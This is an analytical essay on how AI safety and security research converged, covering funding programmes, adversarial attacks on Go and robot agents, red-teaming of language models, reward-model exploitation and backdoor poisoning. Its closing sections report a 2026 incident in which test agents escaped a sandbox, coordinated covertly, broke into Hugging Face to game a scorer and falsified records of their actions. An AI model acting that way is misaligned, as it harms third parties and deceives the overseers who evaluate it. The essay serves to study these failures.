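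NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, there were 11 projects, at least two of which used reinforcement learning. Two grants went to members of one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division responsible, told Federal News Network that the problem was how to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. The programme aimed to apply what engineers had learned from bridges and aeroplanes. The awards and this aim are close to the older picture of AI safety, which included robots, rewards and safety engineering.

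The two exclusions may not show what the agencies thought about the relationship between safety and security. DARPA and the NSF have different jobs, and the NSF already had a cybersecurity research programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, so its officials may have wanted to avoid funding the same subject twice. The NSF did fund the excluded topic elsewhere. Its *CAREER* award for "Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems" supports research on attacks against vehicles that use reinforcement learning, and the abstract lists safer transport as one of the benefits.

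The exclusions are also evidence that the fields overlapped, since a funder has little reason to exclude people who wouldn't apply. The NSF ruled out security because it expected security researchers to apply, and DARPA presumably expected applications from people who worked on noise. With these clauses, the two agencies divided a subject that researchers might otherwise have treated as one.

Terms were used inconsistently in DARPA's GARD programme too. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's news release for the programme, called attacks on models an "acute safety challenge". DARPA (2021) again called the problem a safety challenge when it released the programme's tools, but Intel, which led one of the teams, described its part as cybersecurity.

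In 2017 the agency had started a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, for the safety of self-driving vehicles and drones. DARPA (2017) explained that one way to show a driverless car is safe enough is to compare its accident rate with that of human drivers, but that this could take millions of trials over decades. The programme therefore looked for evidence engineers could gather during design and update as the system learned. This is a typical safety problem, but DARPA's briefing for applicants referred to guaranteeing safety properties "in adversarial environments".

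Other funders did not draw this boundary. On 6 March 2023, a week after the NSF published its call, Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, the Cyberagentur, opened a five-year programme named "Robust and Secure Machine Learning". The agency said the programme aimed to make AI more reliable and harder to manipulate, and described it as its largest research programme on AI security so far (Cyberagentur, 2023).

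### Separate workshops, then shared ones

Where researchers met also showed which field they thought they belonged to. AISec, a workshop on AI and security, has run since 2008 alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, one of the main security conferences. It called for papers on subjects such as spam, malware, intrusion detection and privacy. Huang and colleagues presented "Adversarial Machine Learning" there in 2011, and Carlini and Wagner presented their attacks on detection methods there in 2017.

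Two regular workshops on AI safety began at AI conferences in 2019, eleven years after AISec. SafeAI started in January at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and AISafety in August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They shared several organisers, including Huáscar Espinoza, who came from safety engineering, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge. SafeAI's call listed side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight alongside safety standards and certification. The workshops brought together the two safety communities that Ward described in 2020, but did much less to bring in the people who went to AISec.

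In May 2021 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) hosted a workshop on security and safety in machine learning systems. Its organisers included Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, and Ding Zhao, who studied the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon. In their announcement, they described security researchers as studying worst-case attacks and safety researchers as studying constraints a system must obey, such as a rule that a car must not hit pedestrians. They presented the workshop as a first attempt to bring the two communities together.

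That announcement is some of the best evidence that the split was real, because people working on these problems described two communities at the time, whereas Qi and colleagues did so with hindsight in 2024. However, organisers have a reason to emphasise a gap that their workshop will fill, and the 2017 Oxford meeting that led to "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had already brought safety and cybersecurity experts together. The announcement also describes safety more narrowly than the safety agendas do, because it assumes that the designer can write down the constraint, which would already solve a good part of the specification problem.

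The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop of December 2022 went further by counting attacks as a branch of safety. Its organisers were Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt, Song and Victoria Krakovna, who between them had helped write "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "AI Safety Gridworlds". They asked for papers under the four headings of the 2021 agenda, renaming External Safety "systemic safety". Researchers no longer had to connect safety and security to submit a paper on adversarial examples.

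Two months later, security researchers held the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in Raleigh, North Carolina. Its organisers included Nicolas Papernot, known for his attacks on models that the attacker can only query. The call for papers covered new attacks and defences, as AISec's had, but also fairness, interpretability and ways of verifying a model's properties. Both meetings mixed the fields, but each used its own side's umbrella term, "safety" at NeurIPS and "secure and trustworthy" at SaTML.

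Some researchers had started building shared venues before chatbots made the overlap between safety and security much more obvious. Organisers issued the calls for both meetings before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

### Why safety funders wanted security experts

Some people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI were recruiting security specialists well before 2023. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. In *Information Security Careers for GCR Reduction* (2019), Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued that security expertise might be crucial to reducing global catastrophic risks (GCR), including those from AI. They encouraged people to consider starting to train early, because few people had both the expertise and a strong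 interest in such risks, and the expertise takes years to acquire.

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim developed the case in *Information Security Considerations for AI and the Long Term Future* (2022). Ladish worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Heim studied AI governance. They expected advanced AI systems to become valuable enough that governments and other capable attackers would try to steal them. A developer's precautions do little good if someone else can take the model and run it without them. Protection against a determined state is slow to build, so a company has to hire people to protect a dangerous model before it has one.

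This argument connects safety to security but not to adversarial machine learning. Zabel, Muehlhauser, Ladish and Heim had in mind experts who would secure networks, computers and staff accounts. DARPA called this work generic cybersecurity and left it out of GARD. The argument gives alignment researchers no reason to read papers about adversarial examples.

A few researchers crossed between the fields in their technical work. A year after "Concrete Problems", Steinhardt published *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) with Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. Carlini, who had come to safety from security research, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Ladish later founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour and abilities in AI systems.

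These are three prominent people, so their careers don't show how common such moves were. Steinhardt's case shows that a leading safety researcher could do respected work on a standard security problem as early as 2017, so an inability to learn both fields doesn't explain why they stayed separate.

### Two entries in a government framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate entries. The other five are valid and reliable, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed.

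Following an international standard, NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. NIST cites adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft as common security concerns. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events or changes, or return to normal afterwards. NIST's concept of security includes resilience but also covers protection against attacks.

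NIST's entries for safety and security follow different criteria, as the IAEA glossary's do, so an attack that injures somebody falls under both. NIST put robustness, which both fields claimed, under a third entry, "valid and reliable".

NIST warned that the characteristics on its list affect one another and can require trade-offs, and listing them separately doesn't mean that separate teams have to handle them. But an organisation that gives each one to a different department would reproduce the division that already existed between safety and security research.

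### The institutes change their names

Governments set up AI safety institutes after Britain held an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Within three years, none of the bodies below had "safety" in its name.

| Country | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (by October 2026) |
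| United States | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium (May 2026) |

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced his institute's new name at the time of the Munich Security Conference. He said the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Home Office to set up a team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

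Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They were mostly right, since the institute's first plan, from November 2023, already prioritised dangerous abilities that people could misuse, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control over AI. But the plan also included effects on society, and critics saw a loss in that area. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope.

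The institute continued to support alignment research, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Although the institute has "security" in its name, this research would have fitted easily into the early safety agendas.

Kyle also meant something different by "security" than the researchers who attacked spam filters and image classifiers did. Most of his examples were of criminals and hostile states using a working system to hurt people, so the new name isn't good evidence that adversarial machine learning had taken over AI safety.

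The American change had a different political background. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He wanted the new centre to support innovation while checking that commercial systems met national security standards. It would test models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, assess foreign systems for dangers such as backdoors, and oppose foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome.

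Much of the testing continued. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from May 2026, reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff could measure what the models could do. The centre had also started an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* listed research on agents' security and identity as one of three aims, alongside industry standards and open protocols. It gave American technological dominance as part of the initiative's purpose.

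The consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advised the US institute kept its old name until the end of May 2026. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reported the change alongside the Republican Party's 2024 promise to repeal President Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. NIST said that the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and the adoption of American AI, and that some earlier work would continue. One of the six groups it planned would restart work on chemical and biological security. Another would study weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, including faulty reasoning, which is an accident problem, and susceptibility to attack, which is a security problem.

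It is hard to tell how much the consortium's work changed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

The US centre's latest name probably has nothing to do with safety or security. By October 2026 President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relays a report that, under Marine Corps guidance on the order, the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules on security, privacy and responsible use unchanged. The centre's new name, which NIST was using by November, makes the same substitution and does not indicate any additional testing.

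Larger changes came without a change of name. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

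The centre was already weak. It had no permanent leader, after one director lasted days and the next a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress asked why.

Critics told the Associated Press that political control might lead the centre to soften or hide findings that the technology industry disliked. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to the administration treating model safety as a national security matter, because this justifies secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Defenders of the arrangement replied that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

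NIST did publish a draft for public comment on 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as making a weapon. Such guidance may help others run better tests, but Congress and the public can't learn from it how any particular model performed.

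## Experiments that brought the two fields onto the same problems

In May 2019, three months after DARPA invited proposals for GARD, six researchers at Berkeley published an attack on simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. Safety researchers had mostly used such robots to illustrate accidents, but here an opponent was trying to make them fail. One of the six was Stuart Russell, who had helped write the 2016 agenda that made security a branch of robust AI.

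### An opponent that wins by lying down

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents altered the images that an agent received. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) argued that this gave the attacker too much power, since a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't add noise to its camera images. In its experiments, the attacker could therefore control only another player in the same game.

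In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, which here meant playing against old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ the blocker's action, $a_v$ the runner's action and $\pi_v$ the runner's fixed way of choosing it. If $T$ determines what happens next in the two-player game, the blocker faces

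$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

A frozen runner is a fixed part of the blocker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find a way to beat it. The blocker received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the runner's training.

The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner usually fell over too, although nothing had touched it. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues also tested a "masked" runner, which could not see what its opponent was doing.

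| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

Masking the runner's view of the blocker made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

Unfamiliarity alone didn't explain the result. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so the runner could cope with unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had designed to defeat it. The runner would have passed a test for distributional shift that used only such opponents. The evidence was less clear in a penalty shoot-out game, where random and limp opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

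Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to around 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the attacker lost the ability to play against normal blockers. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new attackers that won at least as often as the first. These physically tripped the runner, so the retraining seems to have removed the original confusion.

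Gleave and colleagues addressed both fields. They warned people who deploy such agents about a threat they might not have considered, and they recommended using adversarial opponents to find unexpected failures even where nobody is hostile. The people they thanked for comments included Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on "AI Safety Gridworlds", and the computer security researcher Dawn Song. Acknowledgements are weaker evidence of contact than co-authorship, but these show that people from both fields read the work before publication.

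### Go programs that lose to a bad player

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, which may have been why they were vulnerable. Some of the same researchers tested this explanation on Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. Programs had far surpassed people at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

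KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, however, it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the attack and found a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent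 for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

The second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It lost to human amateurs, so it had learned to exploit KataGo's weakness without learning to play Go well.

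People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. One had attacker and defender take turns improving for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

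| Defence | Earlier attacks | New or retrained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | Won 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | Won 47% at 4,096 visits |
| The same, continued to May 2024 | Largely stopped the original attack | Won 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Won a few per cent | Won 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | Won 2.5% at 512 visits | Won 78% at 65,536 visits |

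The defences worked much better against attacks KataGo had already been exposed to than against new ones. Most of the new attacks still used a ring, but its size or the stones inside it differed in ways that hardly matter to a human player. One adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and it beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

This was familiar to security researchers. A defence had again looked strong until somebody trained an attack against it, which is why their field insists on testing against adaptive attackers. The results were less expected for safety researchers, because they weakened a 2017 argument by Leike and colleagues that agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems, since doing so earns reward. KataGo had practised only against itself, which gave it little reward for trying a strategy that any competent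 player would punish. Tseng and colleagues suspect for this reason that self-play caused the weakness, but they haven't shown that it did.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker could also practise against a frozen copy, whereas a program that learned from its defeats would keep changing. Still, there were signs of progress. One new adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues think ways of generating varied attacks with less computing might eventually produce a robust program.

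### A broken defence that still helped

The Go defences mostly failed by the security field's standard. Such a defence may still be useful, depending on what else it does, which researchers have measured in image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced tests for changes that happen without an attacker, including blur, snow, fog and camera noise.

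One of the tests uses short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or growing brighter. A reliable classifier should keep giving the same label. If the label changes $k$ times in all across $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the "flip probability" is

$$\frac{k}{m(n-1)}$$

Flip probability is the share of steps at which the label changes. When pictures gradually changed in scale, a standard classifier had a flip probability of 15.6 per cent, so its label would change nearly five times on average over thirty steps.

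Hendrycks and Dietterich then tested a classifier trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that teaches a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its adversarial version. Other researchers had already broken the defence, but it still reduced the average flip probability by 41 per cent on small images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes.

Qi and colleagues later cited this result as a gain against common corruptions, which is a little too broad. The labels were steadier under slight changes, but Hendrycks and Dietterich did not report the same gain on their separate test of accuracy under 75 heavier corruptions. Steadiness is also an incomplete measure of safety, because a classifier that gave every picture the same label would have a flip probability of zero.

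Even so, the result shows that a method can improve safety while failing as a security measure. Ordinary users see fewer sudden label changes, but an attacker who can still find one damaging alteration to nearly every picture succeeds about as often as before.

A laboratory that tested the defence only against attacks might discard it, even though it could help a camera work in the rain. Testing it only with rain might lead a laboratory to install the same classifier at a locked door, where people have a reason to fool it.

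### From robots to language models

By 2022 safety researchers were becoming more interested in language models, which first learn to predict text and need no body, game or numerical goal to do so. The office robot was therefore a poor illustration of what could go wrong. Reinforcement learning still mattered because developers had begun to use it for safety training, in which they fine-tune a language model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

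In a common training method, people compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the preference model, to predict these choices and turn them into scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. The scores play the same role as the reward for cleaning in the imaginary office.

Safety training also gave attackers a specific behavior to defeat. A model trained only to predict text is doing what it was trained to do when it continues an insulting paragraph with another insult. Once its developers have trained it to refuse, the same insult is a failure, and anyone who can send the model a message can try to cause it. This resembles evading an image classifier, because the attacker looks for an input that makes the model break a rule its developers tried to teach it.

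Brundage and colleagues recommended red teaming in 2018, and Anthropic tried it on a large scale in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both this paper and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers and asked them to make an AI assistant "behave badly". The workers held open-ended conversations, usually of one to four turns, and did not know which model they were talking to. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters.

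Ganguli and colleagues also used the workers' choices as training data. They trained the preference models on comparisons from attacks on the largest prompted model, then used the preference models to build two of the safer assistants among the four kinds they tested.

| Assistant | How it worked | Did larger models resist better? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one sample conversation to imitate | No clear trend |
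| Prompted | The same, with 14 examples of good behaviour | No clear trend |
| Filtered | Wrote 16 replies and kept the two that the preference model rated least harmful | No clear trend, but the hardest to attack at every size |
| Trained with human feedback | Learned by reinforcement learning to earn high preference scores | Yes |

The result for the prompted assistant is a good argument for attack-style testing. The same company had earlier found, using a fixed set of questions, that prompting made models noticeably less harmful. But when people could choose their own questions and follow up on the answers, the prompted assistant was not significantly harder to attack than the plain one. The filtered assistant's strong score was less impressive because it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

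This was a mild test by the standards of security research. Anthropic paid most of the workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and did not know their expertise. About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also let workers decide what counted as harmful. The finding that larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack therefore applies to crowdworkers who spent a few minutes on each conversation, and a determined expert might have found otherwise.

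In 2023, safety-trained language models proved vulnerable to jailbreaks. That December, in a talk titled *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* (Song, 2023), Dawn Song urged a safety audience to design safety mechanisms that could withstand attackers. Her group had found that OpenAI's GPT-4 could outperform its predecessor, GPT-3.5, under ordinary conditions but be more vulnerable under attack, possibly because it followed instructions better. She added that research on attacks had advanced enormously, while research on defences had progressed extremely slowly.

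Song's finding and the one by Ganguli and colleagues are compatible because they come from comparisons of different models under different attacks. Together they suggest that a more capable model may be easier or harder to attack depending on how its developers trained it and who is attacking it.

### When training acts as the attacker

In the experiments so far, the attacker was a person or an agent that a person had trained to win. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR AI, a safety research non-profit whose staff had worked on the Go experiments, argued that alignment has a similar problem even without an outside attacker. The paper challenged a common assumption among safety researchers that systems would naturally become robust to attack as they became more capable.

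Many plans for alignment use one AI system to help train or check another. In training with human feedback, a preference model helps train the language model by scoring its outputs. As Hendrycks and colleagues had argued of learned reward functions in 2021, training then favours whatever the scoring network overrates. A simple procedure that repeatedly changes the language model to raise its score is enough to exploit these errors, even if the language model neither understands them nor intends to exploit them. Many successful attacks on image classifiers use equally simple procedures.

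FAR AI extended the argument to other alignment methods by asking how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how strong its incentive to do so would be. It rated the risk as high when the helper supplies the reward, and lower for imitation, in which a system copies human examples, and for tools that only inspect a finished system. Inspection becomes riskier if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, because the adjustments then amount to a search for problems the tool will miss.

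There was already evidence of the problem in language models. Preference models sometimes give high scores to gibberish, so developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi$ the model in training and $\hat r(y)$ the preference model's score for an answer $y$. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

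where KL measures how much the two models' behaviour differs and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the new model always gave the same answer, the penalty would be $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of $1/\pi_0(y)$, so answers that the original model rarely gave would cost the most.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and a sensible answer scores 6. The original model gave that answer one time in ten, so the penalty is about 1.2 and the total is 4.8. A string of gibberish scores 10, but the original model produced it one time in a million, so the penalty is 6.9 and the total is 3.1, and training favours the sensible answer. If the preference model overrated the gibberish slightly more and scored it 12, its total would be 5.1 and training would favour it instead. A larger $\beta$ would prevent that, but it would also limit useful changes.

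FAR AI considered several objections to its argument, including that a helper can make mistakes without causing a disaster. It imagined a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, wrongly gives 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs, and takes away 10 points for a crash. An attacker could use stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the car would still lose points for crashing.

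This is a good objection to the idea that every adversarial example threatens alignment, but it depends on the reward model being right about crashes, and a learned model may make mistakes about things that matter. Developers would need separate evidence that the reward model is reliable where mistakes would do the most harm.

Another reason for optimism is that people can correct a preference model during training if they notice the problem in time. In an earlier experiment, a system learned to fool the people judging it by appearing to grasp an object when it hadn't.

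FAR AI's researchers guessed that adversarial robustness had a 20 per cent chance of being solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45 per cent chance of being solved afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance of never being solved. These guesses led FAR AI to recommend research on alignment methods that still work when some of the helper AI systems are vulnerable, much as computer security experts limit what each program can do in case an attacker takes it over.

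### How well safeguards held in 2025

Developers have since added protection around their models, including filters on inputs and outputs. In late 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, reported that attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to a trade press summary, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

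The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.5$$

and $p$ would be about 6.7 per cent. The same safeguards would stop 93 per cent of single attempts, and an attacker with twenty attempts would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and some requests are harder than others, so this is only a rough guide. The figure also predates the models of 2026 and can't show whether their safeguards are stronger.

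A few hundred malicious documents in the training data could be enough to plant a backdoor, and defending against them took far more work than adding them. Help Net Security also relayed a finding that a model fine-tuned to give insecure coding advice later gave unsafe instructions on unrelated subjects. An attacker could cause this by tampering with the training data, and a developer could cause it accidentally by being careless about the quality of the code.

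## How the two fields read the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. Nobody had told them to. Many safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, while many security practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. The disagreement is a good test of how far the two fields have merged, because both were looking at the same event.

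### What the agents were after

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report of August 2026 that the test ran in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

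OpenAI's agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents until 20 July.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

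METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The attack had at first looked like an attempt to steal the answers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. But according to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. After reading a published paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they had no honest way to pass such a check.

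OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's technical report is closer to the earlier explanation and describes agents looking for solutions online. Both explanations describe reward hacking, but they suggest different fixes. If the agents were looking for answers, hiding the answers better might have stopped them. If they were trying to understand the scorer, they could have targeted almost anything that revealed how OpenAI ran its tests.

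The impossible tasks clearly mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task, and some called it unethical. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took this as permission. An alignment researcher would say that the hesitant agent had adopted another agent's goal, while a security specialist would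 recognise the old trick of getting past a guard by sounding official.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results might help other agents, which fits badly with the older theory of reward-maximising agents. METR found agents recruiting volunteers for these experiments, sometimes under heavy pressure. Some volunteers expected to fail anyway and may have had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

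Other organisations have had similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk that Meta and the testing company Irregular had also had such incidents.

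### What the investigators could not establish

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes any omission important to its conclusions. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't question the research model that led the attack.

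METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded several of the questions that matter most here: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR had earlier described what a full investigation of such an incident would involve and, The Decoder reported, acknowledged that it could take weeks or months.

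There are too few known cases to calculate how often AI agents behave this way. Most come from tests of hacking ability, in which developers remove safeguards and reward persistence. OpenAI later found that running ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That suggests the July figures would badly overstate the danger from an ordinary chatbot. But people hear only about incidents that are detected and disclosed, so there may be others.

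### A failure of alignment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long been sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, described the split in a September 2026 essay for their publication, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that the safety community saw the incidents largely as a crisis for alignment. They said it expects agents to learn to hide their reasoning, and loss of control to become more common and more damaging as agents improve.

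Paul Christiano helped invent training with human feedback, later headed safety at the US government's AI institute, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, he spoke of "an escalating conflict with the AI systems we build" and called the available fixes promising but partial. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years, though he admits that no one can calculate the probability from a model or past cases.

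In Christiano's view, as summarised by Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim for complete control. Those are large exceptions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. Wherever METR found a stated reason for tampering, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The same methods could have misled people, so the finding is alarming as evidence of the agents' ability, but rather less so as evidence of their motives.

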